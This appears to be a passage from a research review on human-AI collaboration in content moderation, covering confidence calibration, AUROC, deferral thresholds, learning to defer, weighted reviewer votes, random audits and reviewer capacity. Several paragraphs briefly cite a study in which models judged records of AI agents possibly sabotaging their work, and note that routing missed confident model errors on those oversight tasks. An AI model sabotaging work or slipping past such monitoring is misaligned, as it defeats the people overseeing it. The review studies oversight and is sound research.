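These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the AI systems were image classifiers or simple statistical models, and for 65 of the 370 effects the researchers only simulated an AI. The average effect of combining a person and an AI, compared with the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, but the 2023 figure was not clearly different from zero.

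The meta-analysis also has little evidence on the design that moderation platforms use most, in which the software settles some items and people settle others. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their four effects averaged +0.22 against the better party, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.87, too wide to establish a gain or a loss. The experiment closest to a moderation pipeline was an image study by Hemmer and colleagues in 2023. Their model estimated how confident a person would be about each image, labelled those on which its own confidence was higher, and passed the rest to the person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone and 67% for people alone. Dividing the work well can therefore avoid the losses found in the wider literature, even when the AI is the better party.

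In another of the three, physical therapists corrected the features an AI system used to assess patients before the system made its assessment. With these corrections, the system was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. But in the third experiment, people who edited an AI's summaries of online posts produced worse summaries (5.5 out of 7) than people who wrote their own (5.8).

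### Do people and language models find the same posts hard?

If people and language models struggle with the same posts, a reviewer may have little to add where the model needs help. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty When Reasoning About Content*, compared how much effort people and models put into moderation decisions. He created 210,000 artificial social media posts that varied in their slurs, topic, author and number of likes. Then 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of posts and chose the one in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged the same pairs.

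Davidson made some pairs harder by using the same slur in both posts, so that the choice had to rest on something else. People took 31% longer on these pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning. Across the 28 possible combinations of slurs, people's average time and a model's average amount of reasoning had a correlation of between 0.85 and 0.93. For single decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. One person's response time is noisy, and even a perfect prediction from the features Davidson varied, leaving out interactions between them, would have reached only about 0.26. The same kinds of comparison are hard for both people and models, but the length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether a particular person will struggle with a particular pair.

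People and models can find the same posts hard but make different mistakes on them. On the fifth of pairs that took a model the most reasoning, it chose the same post as the person in 51% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. On the fifth that took the least, they agreed in 75% to 95% of cases. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so on the hardest pairs some models agreed with people barely more often than chance. When a person and a model disagree often, combining their judgments could produce better results than the better of the two alone, but it could also produce worse ones.

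Davidson's experiment can't separate the two, because the task had no correct answers. Only one person judged each pair, so it also can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first or with the model. The written reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, mentioned likes and replies more often when both posts had the same slur, sometimes on the grounds that a widely seen post does more harm. Whoever writes the policy decides whether reach should matter. Until they do, nobody can count such a disagreement as an error by the person or the model.

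## Do confidence scores show when a classifier or a reviewer is wrong?

A platform choosing between a reviewer's answer and a classifier's needs some sign of which is likely to be wrong. It usually uses a confidence score, which is either the classifier's estimate of the probability that its label is right or the reviewer's rating of how sure they are. These scores can be too high or too low overall. They can also be similar for right and wrong answers, which is harder to fix.

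### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of being right. Of all the posts that a classifier labels with 80% confidence, 80% should have the correct label. If *ŷ* is the label, *y* the truth and *c* the confidence, calibration means that

Pr(*ŷ* = *y* | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*.

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a classifier labels ten posts and gets seven right. The table shows three sets of confidence scores it might give its labels.

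| Score | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | All at 70% | All at 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | All at 99% | All at 95% | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | Four at 80%, three at 60% | One at 80%, two at 60% | 0 | 0.62 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated because 70% of the labels are right, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the three errors. A reviewer using the overconfident score would find all three by reading the three lowest-scoring posts, even though that score is badly calibrated.

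The table's fourth column is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|,

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. With ten equal bins, all the overconfident scores fall between 90% and 100%. Their average is 97.8%, and 70% of the answers are right, so the error is 27.8 points.

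AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The mixed score gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 8 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer scores higher in 3, so AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62.

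Real scores aren't far above the AUROC of 0.5 expected from chance. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. For the human committees, the confidence score was the agreement among the three raters, which had an AUROC of 0.64. All three scores give some indication of which answers are wrong, but many wrong answers still get higher scores than right ones.

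Combining several tasks can make confidence scores look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than they are within each task. If a model is 90% confident on every item of an easy task and 50% confident on every item of a hard one, its scores will rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well overall, but not at all within either task. Shi and colleagues' figures cover 1,936 questions from seven datasets, so the scores could separate right from wrong less well within a single moderation queue.

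### Rescaling

Poor calibration is often fixable. With a sample of items whose answers are known, a team can fit a curve that converts each raw score into the rate at which answers with that score are right. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

rescaled confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*as* + *b*)</sup>),

where *s* is the raw score and the team chooses *a* and *b* to fit the sample. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can rise or stay level but never fall. In the ten-post example, it would move the overconfident scores from 99% to 100% and from 95% to 0%. It could do nothing for the flat score, because all ten posts would still share one value.

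Both methods are monotone (Platt scaling as long as *a* is positive), so they never reverse the order of two items scored by the same source. AUROC therefore stays the same unless a flat step in the staircase creates ties. But rescaling a person's scores and a machine's scores with separate curves can change which of them appears more confident about an item, and therefore which answer is chosen by a rule that accepts the more confident one.

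Shi and colleagues' rescaling lowered calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09 across all the datasets combined, but the error within individual datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. For example, a model could be 70% confident on two equally large tasks but right 85% of the time on one and 55% on the other. Its combined calibration error would be zero, even though the error on each task is 15 points. A single curve can't correct this because it adjusts a score of 70% by the same amount in both tasks. A platform that reviews one kind of post should expect the within-dataset error unless it has enough labelled posts of that kind to fit a separate curve.

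### Changes in prevalence, policy and language

A curve that fits today may not fit after conditions change. Suppose a team calibrates its scores on a test set in which half the posts are violations. Among posts that score 90% for "violation", violations outnumber harmless posts nine to one. On the platform, only 1% of posts are violations, so harmless posts outnumber violations 99 to one before anyone looks at the score. Provided each kind of post looks the same as it did in the test set, the odds at a score of 90% become

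(9 / 1) × (1 / 99) = 1 / 11,

and only about 8% of those posts are violations. The team can correct this by multiplying every post's odds by the same factor, which leaves the posts in the same order, from least to most likely to break the rules.

Scores can be harder to correct after a policy change. If a platform decides to allow photographs of breastfeeding, a classifier trained under the old rule will keep scoring them as likely violations. Rescaling the scores can't separate these photographs from posts that have the same score but still violate the policy. The platform has to label new examples and retrain the classifier or, if it uses a prompted language model, rewrite the instructions and check the scores again.

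The same confidence score can be less reliable in one language than in another. A classifier might be right 95% of the time at a given score in English and 75% of the time in Tamil, and the platform would notice only if it checked enough Tamil posts separately.

Calibration varies widely between datasets. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are classifiers that screen messages to and from chatbots, on 12 datasets. Several models gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%. WildGuard's calibration error ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% on different sets of user messages, and Llama-Guard's from 9.0% to 68.1%. A good calibration result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another. The datasets differ in how they define unsafe content and in other respects, so the results don't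 isolate the effect of policy or language.

Newer reasoning models have a similar problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a calibration error of 17.6% on familiar kinds of data and 30.5% on unfamiliar ones. Further training lowered these to 9.7% and 18.2%, but the error on unfamiliar data was still nearly twice as high.

### Asking a language model or sampling its answers

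The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) gave a model its own label for the tone of a political advertisement and asked how likely that label was, as a number between 0 and 1. Stated numbers tend to cluster on a few values, and items with the same score can't be ranked. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a remedy that averages the digits the model might have written, weighted by the probability it gave each one. On four datasets, this raised AUROC by 0.9 points over the stated number and by 4.7 points over the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

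The other common method is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 50 runs to check the accuracy of each of 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. The confidence score was the share of usable runs that gave the most common rating, and it was fairly well calibrated. The model doing the checking was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 with a confidence of 62% or less. Those 280 sentences, 15% of the total, accounted for about 111 of the model's roughly 236 errors. A reviewer who saw only those sentences would miss the other 125 or so errors, which the model made with higher confidence.

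Sampling a model several times and checking whether its answers agree can't reveal an error that it makes every time. On 39 unsafe household-robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five runs, according to Shi and colleagues. They also tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on records of AI agents that might have been sabotaging their work. The smaller model gave five identical answers on 62% of the records, and agreement between runs predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.56. The researchers also trained a separate estimator to make that prediction from the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. The estimator reached 0.67 on the same records. Averaged over five datasets, the two methods were too close to separate, at 0.73 for the estimator and 0.70 for sampling, though the estimator cost a fifth as much to run.

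Direct comparisons don't consistently favor either asking a model how confident it is or running it several times and measuring how often its answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested both methods with GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between runs had a higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to discard. With so few questions, either difference could be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a usable confidence figure for only three.

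A model's confidence score can help identify errors in one type of label but not in another. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a model labelled websites by their content and by how they made money, and a researcher checked 100 of them. The content labels matched the researcher's on 83.5% of sites where the model's confidence was at least 0.90 and on 61.9% of the rest. The labels for how sites made money matched on 86.1% of the high-confidence sites and 90.5% of the others. Only 21 sites were in the lower-confidence group, but the result is a good reason to check a score against known answers for each rule it will be used on.

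### Reviewers' confidence and speed

There is less evidence on whether reviewers know when they are wrong. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), two groups of people labelled emails and rated their confidence. Confidence tracked accuracy better in one group than in the other, so a platform can't assume that "fairly sure" indicates the same accuracy from every reviewer.

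*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares how often a language model agreed with confident and unsure annotators. When the model gave its highest confidence rating, it agreed with confident annotators at least 94% of the time and with unsure ones about two-thirds of the time. When its rating was one step lower, it agreed with confident annotators no more often than chance. These figures measure agreement with a model, so they don't show how often the confident annotators were right.

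Software can record decision time without asking reviewers how confident they are, but decision time is a weak guide to how hard an item is and an even weaker guide to errors. In Davidson's hate-speech experiment, people took longer on average over harder comparisons, but individual times were very noisy. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an average of 55 seconds for both correct and incorrect annotations. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators spent nearly the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disputed. Their median time per tweet also fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, so a fixed limit for "too fast" would have flagged far more of the later work.

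Time spent on a task may be more useful for comparing people than for comparing decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators who spent more time overall were more accurate, although they also changed more labels that were already right. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) suggests predicting errors by combining time with the annotator's past performance and the task's difficulty.

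### Test items, calibration sessions and weighted votes

Moderation and document-review teams also use "calibration" to mean aligning reviewers on one standard so that they give the same item the same label.

A team can check this by mixing items with known answers into a reviewer's queue. These test items measure the reviewer's accuracy directly, but a small number gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer gets 45 of 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%, which is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. The estimate also applies only to posts like the test items, and only if the reviewer can't recognize them as a test.

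In a calibration session, reviewers label the same items and then discuss their differences, usually with someone who knows the policy well. Discussion alone can make reviewers consistent without making them equally accurate, as happened with the two students in Webber's experiment. A session therefore needs someone with authority over the rule. Teams seem to decide how often to hold sessions mostly by custom.

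Teams can also give more weight to reliable reviewers. Take a flagged post from the worked example, in which 900 of the 2,880 flags were real violations. One reviewer who is right 95% of the time upholds the flag, and two who are right 60% of the time reject it. A majority vote would clear the post. If the reviewers' errors are unrelated, the odds that it breaks the rules are

(900 / 1,980) × (95 / 5) × (40 / 60)² ≈ 3.8,

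or a probability of about 79%, so a weighted vote would remove it.

The reviewers' reliability is usually unknown. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates it from the labels alone. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each reviewer matches them. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) explains that the method can allow for a reviewer who is better at recognizing one class than another. But if most reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the method may treat their reading as correct and give a low reliability estimate to the one reviewer who understood the rule. Test items guard against this because their answers come from outside the group.

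*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook built this approach into CLARA, a system that estimates each reviewer's error rates, treats the classifier's score as another reviewer and requests more labels only when confidence in the combined decision is too low. Facebook reports that when the company used CLARA, it needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting, a saving in labour. The researchers used simulated mistakes and simulated true answers to show how accuracy changed with the number of labels.

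Its successor, Theodon, also lets a reviewer's accuracy vary with the classifier's score. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues tested it in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022) on sentences from film reviews that online workers had labelled positive or negative. With up to three labels per sentence, calibration error was 13.6% for majority voting, 9.5% for a model like Dawid and Skene's and 6.6% for Theodon.

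As the classifier's score for "positive" rose, the worker who had labelled the most sentences recognized more of the positive ones but also mistook more of the negative ones for positive. This worker was therefore most likely to be wrong about a negative sentence when the classifier was confidently wrong about it too. A team that relied on the worker's overall accuracy would miss this pattern and overestimate how much evidence the worker's agreement added to a high score.

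## Which items should be sent to a person?

A deferral policy determines which items the classifier decides alone and which go to a reviewer. The simplest policy uses only the classifier's confidence. More complex policies also estimate whether the reviewer would do better on the item, which is harder to know.

### A threshold on confidence

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the standard cost-based policy to Chow, who published it in 1970. Chow let a classifier decline to answer, or "reject" an item, at a fixed price. Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*. If the classifier's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the classifier should reject the item when

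*p* < 1 − *c*.

If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, a person should review every item on which the classifier is less than 90% confident.

When the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrongful removal as 10 and a missed violation as 50. If a post has a probability *q* of breaking the rules, the average loss is 10(1 − *q*) from removing it and 50*q* from leaving it up. Both are greater than the loss from a review when *q* is between 2% and 90%, so the software should leave up posts below 2%, remove those above 90% and send the rest to a person.

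Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows this and proposes a separate threshold for each class when the probabilities contain estimation errors. Calibration therefore matters more here than for ranking items. A platform with a fixed number of reviewers can choose what share of items to send them and set the threshold to match, without deciding how harmful each error is.

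### Adding the reviewer's accuracy

Chow's fixed price treats reviewers as equally good at every item. In practice they are better at some than at others. Let *a* be the machine's chance of being right about a particular item, *h* the reviewer's chance, *L* the cost of an error and *k* the cost of a review. If the machine decides, the expected cost is (1 − *a*)*L*. If the reviewer decides, it is (1 − *h*)*L* + *k*. The item should go to the reviewer when

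(*h* − *a*) × *L* > *k*.

If an error costs $10 and a review costs $0.50, a review is worthwhile only when the reviewer is more than 5 percentage points more likely than the machine to be right about that item. For reviewers who are right 90% of the time on average, a single threshold would send them every post on which the machine's confidence is below 85%. That would include a garbled video on which the machine and the reviewer are each 60% likely to be right, so the platform would spend $0.50 without reducing expected errors. It would also fail to send a local political joke on which the machine is 88% likely to be right and the reviewer 98%, although a review would lower the expected cost of errors by $1.00.

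Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors are equally bad and reviews carry no penalty, the best policy sends an item to the person whenever the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. They note that a penalty for each review can be added. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes a fixed penalty for consulting the expert, in addition to the penalty for the expert's errors.

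*h* is hard to estimate before the reviewer has looked at the item. A reviewer may have information the machine lacks, such as the history between two users. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the router has to predict when this information will help without having access to it.

### Training the classifier and the router together

One way to apply the cost rule is to train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag object that this classifier never adapts to the reviewer. In their example, the data fall into two groups, and the reviewer labels the larger one perfectly. The classifier can only separate the classes with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups, so if it trains on all the data, it will probably fit neither. It would do better to learn only the smaller group and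 leave the larger one to the reviewer.

Learning to defer trains the classifier and the router together so that this can happen. Let *ŷ* be the machine's label, *v* the reviewer's and *y* the truth, and let *r* be 1 if the item goes to the reviewer and 0 if it doesn't. A square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Training aims to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*) × [*ŷ* ≠ *y*] + *r* × [*v* ≠ *y*].

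Only the final decision on each item is scored, whether the classifier or the reviewer makes it, so the classifier's errors on items the reviewer decides do not affect the score.

Computers can't easily minimise this quantity directly, because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth one by treating "ask a person" as an extra label. For moderation, the model would divide a total of 1 among three options: "violation", "harmless" and "ask a person". If *s* is the share it gives an option, the training loss for one item is

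−log *s*(*y*) − [*v* = *y*] × log *s*(ask a person).

The first term rewards the model for giving weight to the correct label. The second applies only when the reviewer was right, and rewards the model for giving weight to "ask a person". Suppose that posts of a certain kind are violations 70% of the time and reviewers judge them correctly 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model divides its weight between "violation", "not a violation" and "ask a person" in the proportions 70 : 30 : 90, or about 37%, 16% and 47%. "Ask a person" gets the most weight, which agrees with the rule of choosing whoever is more likely to be right. A further setting can make items the reviewer got right count less, so that the classifier concentrates on the reviewer's mistakes.

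*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compares a model that learns to defer in this way with one that incurs a fixed penalty for each item it passes to a person. The model that learned to defer was more accurate at every rate of deferral, and its best versions outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier. Mozannar and Sontag expect the largest gains when data or model capacity is limited. A platform that uses a language model with written instructions has no classifier to retrain, so it can only train the router.

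The method also needs data that platforms rarely have. Each training item needs a reference label and a reviewer's decision from two different people, or the reviewer will appear to be right every time. Platforms have reviewers' decisions mainly on the items that their existing policy sends to review. To learn how accurate reviewers would be on other items, a platform has to pay them to label items that the classifier would normally decide.

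Reviewers also differ in the mistakes they make. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) criticises an earlier method for new reviewers because it assumes that every reviewer in the training data labelled every item. *L2CU* instead groups people who make similar mistakes and assigns a newcomer to a group after a short test with known answers. This method is designed for a different arrangement, in which a person labels every item and a model then corrects the labels.

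*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes a method for choosing which people to ask about each item, using records of how often each person mistakes one class for another. In simulations with real people's image labels, this worked better than choosing people at random. The method first narrows the list of possible labels, so it is more useful for a queue with many policy categories than for one with a yes/no question.

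A router can also go out of date as reviewers improve. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual raters without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had practised. A router trained on the first round's labels would have sent raters too few items in the later round.

### Rules written by people

Moderators can also decide where to trust a model. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had people write keyword rules before the model was deployed. If a moderator finds that the model performs well on comments containing a certain insult, the moderator adds that word to a list. The system then acts on a comment only if it contains a listed word and the model labels it toxic. In the experiment, the system took no action on other comments, though a platform could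 send them to a person or to another model.

This resembles the AutoModerator tool on Reddit, which lets moderators delete or report every comment containing words they choose. Such rules make mistakes because people also swear without being abusive. Models make mistakes too. When Lai and colleagues ran a version of their model on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to turn it off because it reported too many harmless comments.

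The experiment involved 240 online workers and two models, one trained on comments from the community and one trained on comments from elsewhere. The workers' rules made both models' flags more precise. When combined with these rules, the community-trained model also outperformed keyword rules used alone, while the other model still did worse than keyword rules alone. A platform that buys a general-purpose toxicity model is closer to the second case.

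Lai and colleagues measured precision and how many toxic comments the rules covered, and didn't try to find every violation. They argue that this suits volunteer moderators, who already ignore comments outside their rules. It would be much less suitable for a platform with a legal duty to find certain content. Unlike a threshold, a keyword rule doesn't depend on the model's score, so a moderator who notices that the model is wrong about a certain word can choose not to trust it there, even when its confidence is high.

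Written rules may not carry over to new material. Shi and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions, based on an earlier study, of which questions suit people and which suit AI. The model then assigned each question to a person or the AI before either had answered. Averaged over eight datasets, this routing was 1.1 points less accurate than using the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The routing model also applied the descriptions inconsistently. It changed its choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles when the researchers added worked examples to its instructions, describing the same puzzles as careful execution when it chose people and as formal reasoning when it chose the AI. By contrast, the workers in Lai and colleagues' study wrote their rules while searching the kind of comments the model would judge.

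### A threshold that worked

A simple threshold worked most clearly in Jain and colleagues' test on the 1,918 chatbot sentences described earlier. The AI checker was a version of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to search the web for evidence. The 475 human raters were online workers without specialist training, and each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average. A separate group of trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels.

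Overall, the AI was right more often than the most common human answer, so replacing the AI with people would have made the results worse. Jain and colleagues instead used the human answer only where the AI's confidence was 62% or less:

| | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92.3% | 82.2% |
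| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The second row is calculated here from the other two. The AI was more accurate than people on the sentences where it was confident, but people were more accurate on the rest. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on those, and people's was only 11 points lower.

For any policy of this kind, the gain over the machine alone is

share of items sent × (people's accuracy on them − the machine's).

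People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total. People got about 200 of them right, and the AI got about 169. Using people's answers for these sentences raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points (14.6% × 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%, and reduces total errors from about 236 to 206.

Under the cost rule, those 30 or so corrections were worth the effort only if avoiding an error is worth more than about two hours of a rater's time. The raters produced about 25 ratings an hour, so the 5.5 ratings behind the 10.8-point gain took about 13 minutes. The true threshold is probably higher, since 25 an hour is the pace for all the sentences and the uncertain ones may take longer.

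The 89.3% may also be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold from among those that gave the highest combined accuracy on these same sentences. They acknowledge that they didn't set it on separate data. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. With the later, more practised ratings, the 62% threshold gave 90.3%.

### Why other routers gained so little

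Shi and colleagues tried many more ways of choosing between people and AI, with much weaker results. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a method of rescaling that signal, and a pairing of people with a model. In half of the configurations, the people had worked with AI assistance. Even when the researchers chose each configuration's routing policy after seeing which did best on the test questions, the average result was 0.3 points below using only the people or only the model, whichever was better.

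The next table shows the results for unassisted people on all 3,163 test questions. A model's confidence here is the agreement between its repeated answers.

| Who decides | People and Gemini | People and Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| People alone | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Whichever is more confident | 65.7% | 67.9% |
| People, if the model's confidence is below a threshold | 65.1% | 67.8% |
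| Whichever a fitted formula predicts is right | 64.9% | 68.0% |
| Perfect chooser | 78.1% | 79.1% |

The best policy for Sonnet captured less than a tenth of the possible gain. The first and third policies also can't be applied until a person has answered, so they save no reviewing time. Only the threshold saves time, and it gained less than a point with either model.

The contrast with Jain and colleagues is partly due to scoring. The average of −0.3 compares each configuration with either people or the model, whichever did better on that dataset. On cultural knowledge, for example, choosing the more confident answer raised accuracy from Gemini's 67.0% to 70.0%, but this counts as a loss because people alone scored 71.0%. A platform that had been using Gemini alone would still have gained 3 points. Over all the questions, the best policies gained about 0.9 points over the model alone, compared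 with 1.6 in the fact-checking study.

The studies also used different tasks. Jain and colleagues tested only one, and people happened to do better on it where the AI was unsure. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 on cultural knowledge, but on reasoning puzzles people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17. A threshold on the machine's confidence would therefore help with cultural knowledge and do harm with reasoning puzzles. Pairing people with Sonnet produced the largest gain on factual questions, the task closest to Jain and colleagues', where the fitted formula raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%.

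The confidence signal and the way the rules were fitted probably mattered as well. Jain and colleagues sampled their model 50 times per sentence, which gives a much finer scale than Shi and colleagues' five samples. Shi and colleagues also fitted one threshold for each pairing on training questions from six datasets, then applied it to those six and two others. For Gemini, that threshold sent people only 54 of the 3,163 questions and captured 15 of the 418 corrections they could have made. The fitted formula never selected people over Gemini. A threshold fitted to a single queue might do better. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

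Training a router on past outcomes didn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues trained one on 794 questions to predict whether people or a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, would do better. It sent 95.8% of the test questions to people. On the rest, the model correctly answered 36 questions that people would have got wrong and missed 23 that people would have got right, so the router got only 13 more questions right than people alone. This wasn't a full test of learning to defer, because the model stayed fixed while the router was trained.

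### Confident errors and random audits

Reviewers who see only low-confidence items can't correct the errors an AI makes with high confidence. In the fact-checking study, more than half of the AI's errors were high-confidence ones.

Shi and colleagues found that such errors were concentrated in the tasks where oversight matters most. On unsafe robot instructions, deceptive messages and possible sabotage by AI agents, people could have corrected many of the models' mistakes. Three routing methods, one based on agreement between answers and two based on written descriptions, all missed the same 59% or so of those corrections. On the other five datasets, they missed only 3% or 4%. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its confidence is at the maximum, so even three people who unanimously disagree can only tie with it, and Shi and colleagues' rule gave ties to the model.

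If the policy also keeps reviewers from ever seeing items the classifier is confident about, their decisions can't reveal its errors on those items or provide labels for retraining it on them. A new slang term that the classifier confidently passes as harmless could go unnoticed until users complain.

Raising the threshold so that people see more items is a poor remedy. In the fact-checking study, when the AI was confident about a sentence, it was right about 92% of the time, while people were right about 82% of the time on the same sentences. Sending those sentences to people would have added more errors than it removed. A random audit takes less reviewer time. The platform sends people a small random sample of the items the machine would have decided alone, whatever their scores, and uses the results mainly to measure and fix the system.

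The auditors need to be more reliable than the machine on these items. Going by the accuracy figures, if the online workers had audited the confident sentences, at most about three in ten of their disagreements with the AI would have been real AI errors, and the rest would have been their own mistakes. Specialists, or ordinary reviewers whose disagreements go to a specialist, would give a much better estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

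Measuring rare errors takes a much larger audit than measuring common ones. The AI was wrong on about 7.6% of the sentences it was confident about. A random audit of 200 similar sentences would find about 15 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 12%, which is enough to show that the AI needs attention. But if auditors find no errors in *n* items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In the worked example from the first section, if auditors checked 1,000 of the 97,120 unflagged posts and found no violations, the unflagged posts could still include about 290 violations.

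A platform can audit some groups of posts more heavily, such as those in a language it has rarely tested or those with a very large audience, but it then has to weight the results. If it audits 1% of ordinary posts and 10% of widely seen ones, each error found among the ordinary posts stands for 100 errors, and each one found among the widely seen posts stands for 10. Without the weights, the groups it audited most heavily would count too much in the overall estimate.

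When several audited errors have something in common, the platform can write a rule that sends similar items to people regardless of the classifier's confidence, much as the workers in Lai and colleagues' study identified where to trust a model. Audits can also supply the data for learning to defer. If an ordinary reviewer and a specialist each label the audited items without seeing the machine's answer, the platform gets the correct label from the specialist and learns how well the reviewer does on items that reviewers normally never see.

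## How should scarce reviewer time be used?

The cost rules in the previous section assume that a reviewer is free whenever an item deserves a review. Large platforms rarely have that much capacity. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023 (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*), which is about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Sending one post to review therefore delays or prevents the review of others.

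### Why a fixed threshold fails

The right score threshold for sending posts to human review depends on how many posts arrive and how many reviewers are on shift. Suppose a platform uses a fixed threshold and its reviewers can check 320 posts an hour. In a normal hour, 300 posts pass the threshold and the reviewers keep up. On election night, 600 an hour pass it. After four hours, 1,120 posts are waiting, which is three and a half hours of work even if no more arrive. Early the next morning, only 100 an hour pass, so once reviewers have cleared the backlog, they have time to check another 220 posts an hour that score below the threshold.

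Delays also grow very quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to plan its review queues. In one simulation, moving a queue to a review site in Texas raised the work there by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours out of 1,660 available. The average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343, because the spare time for catching up after a busy spell fell from 59 hours to 7.

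Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to show how badly fixed rules can do. One post arrives in each period, the software gives every post the same score, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in any period. Because the scores are identical, a fixed threshold sends either every post to review or none. If it sends every post, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, and a post that arrives in period 100 waits about 100 periods. If people stop viewing posts after 25 periods, nearly all of these reviews soon come too late to matter. If the threshold sends no posts, the reviewer sits idle.

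### Accuracy at a fixed share of reviews

Kivlichan and colleagues, at Google, proposed measures that include the limit on reviewers. The software ranks all the posts, people decide the top share α, and the software decides the rest. Review efficiency is the share of the reviewed posts that the software would have got wrong. If reviewers never make mistakes,

system accuracy = software's accuracy + α × review efficiency.

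Reviewers make mistakes, so the gain is smaller than α × review efficiency. If the software is wrong on 8% of the posts in a review queue and the reviewers are wrong on 10%, review makes the results worse, even though the formula shows an improvement.

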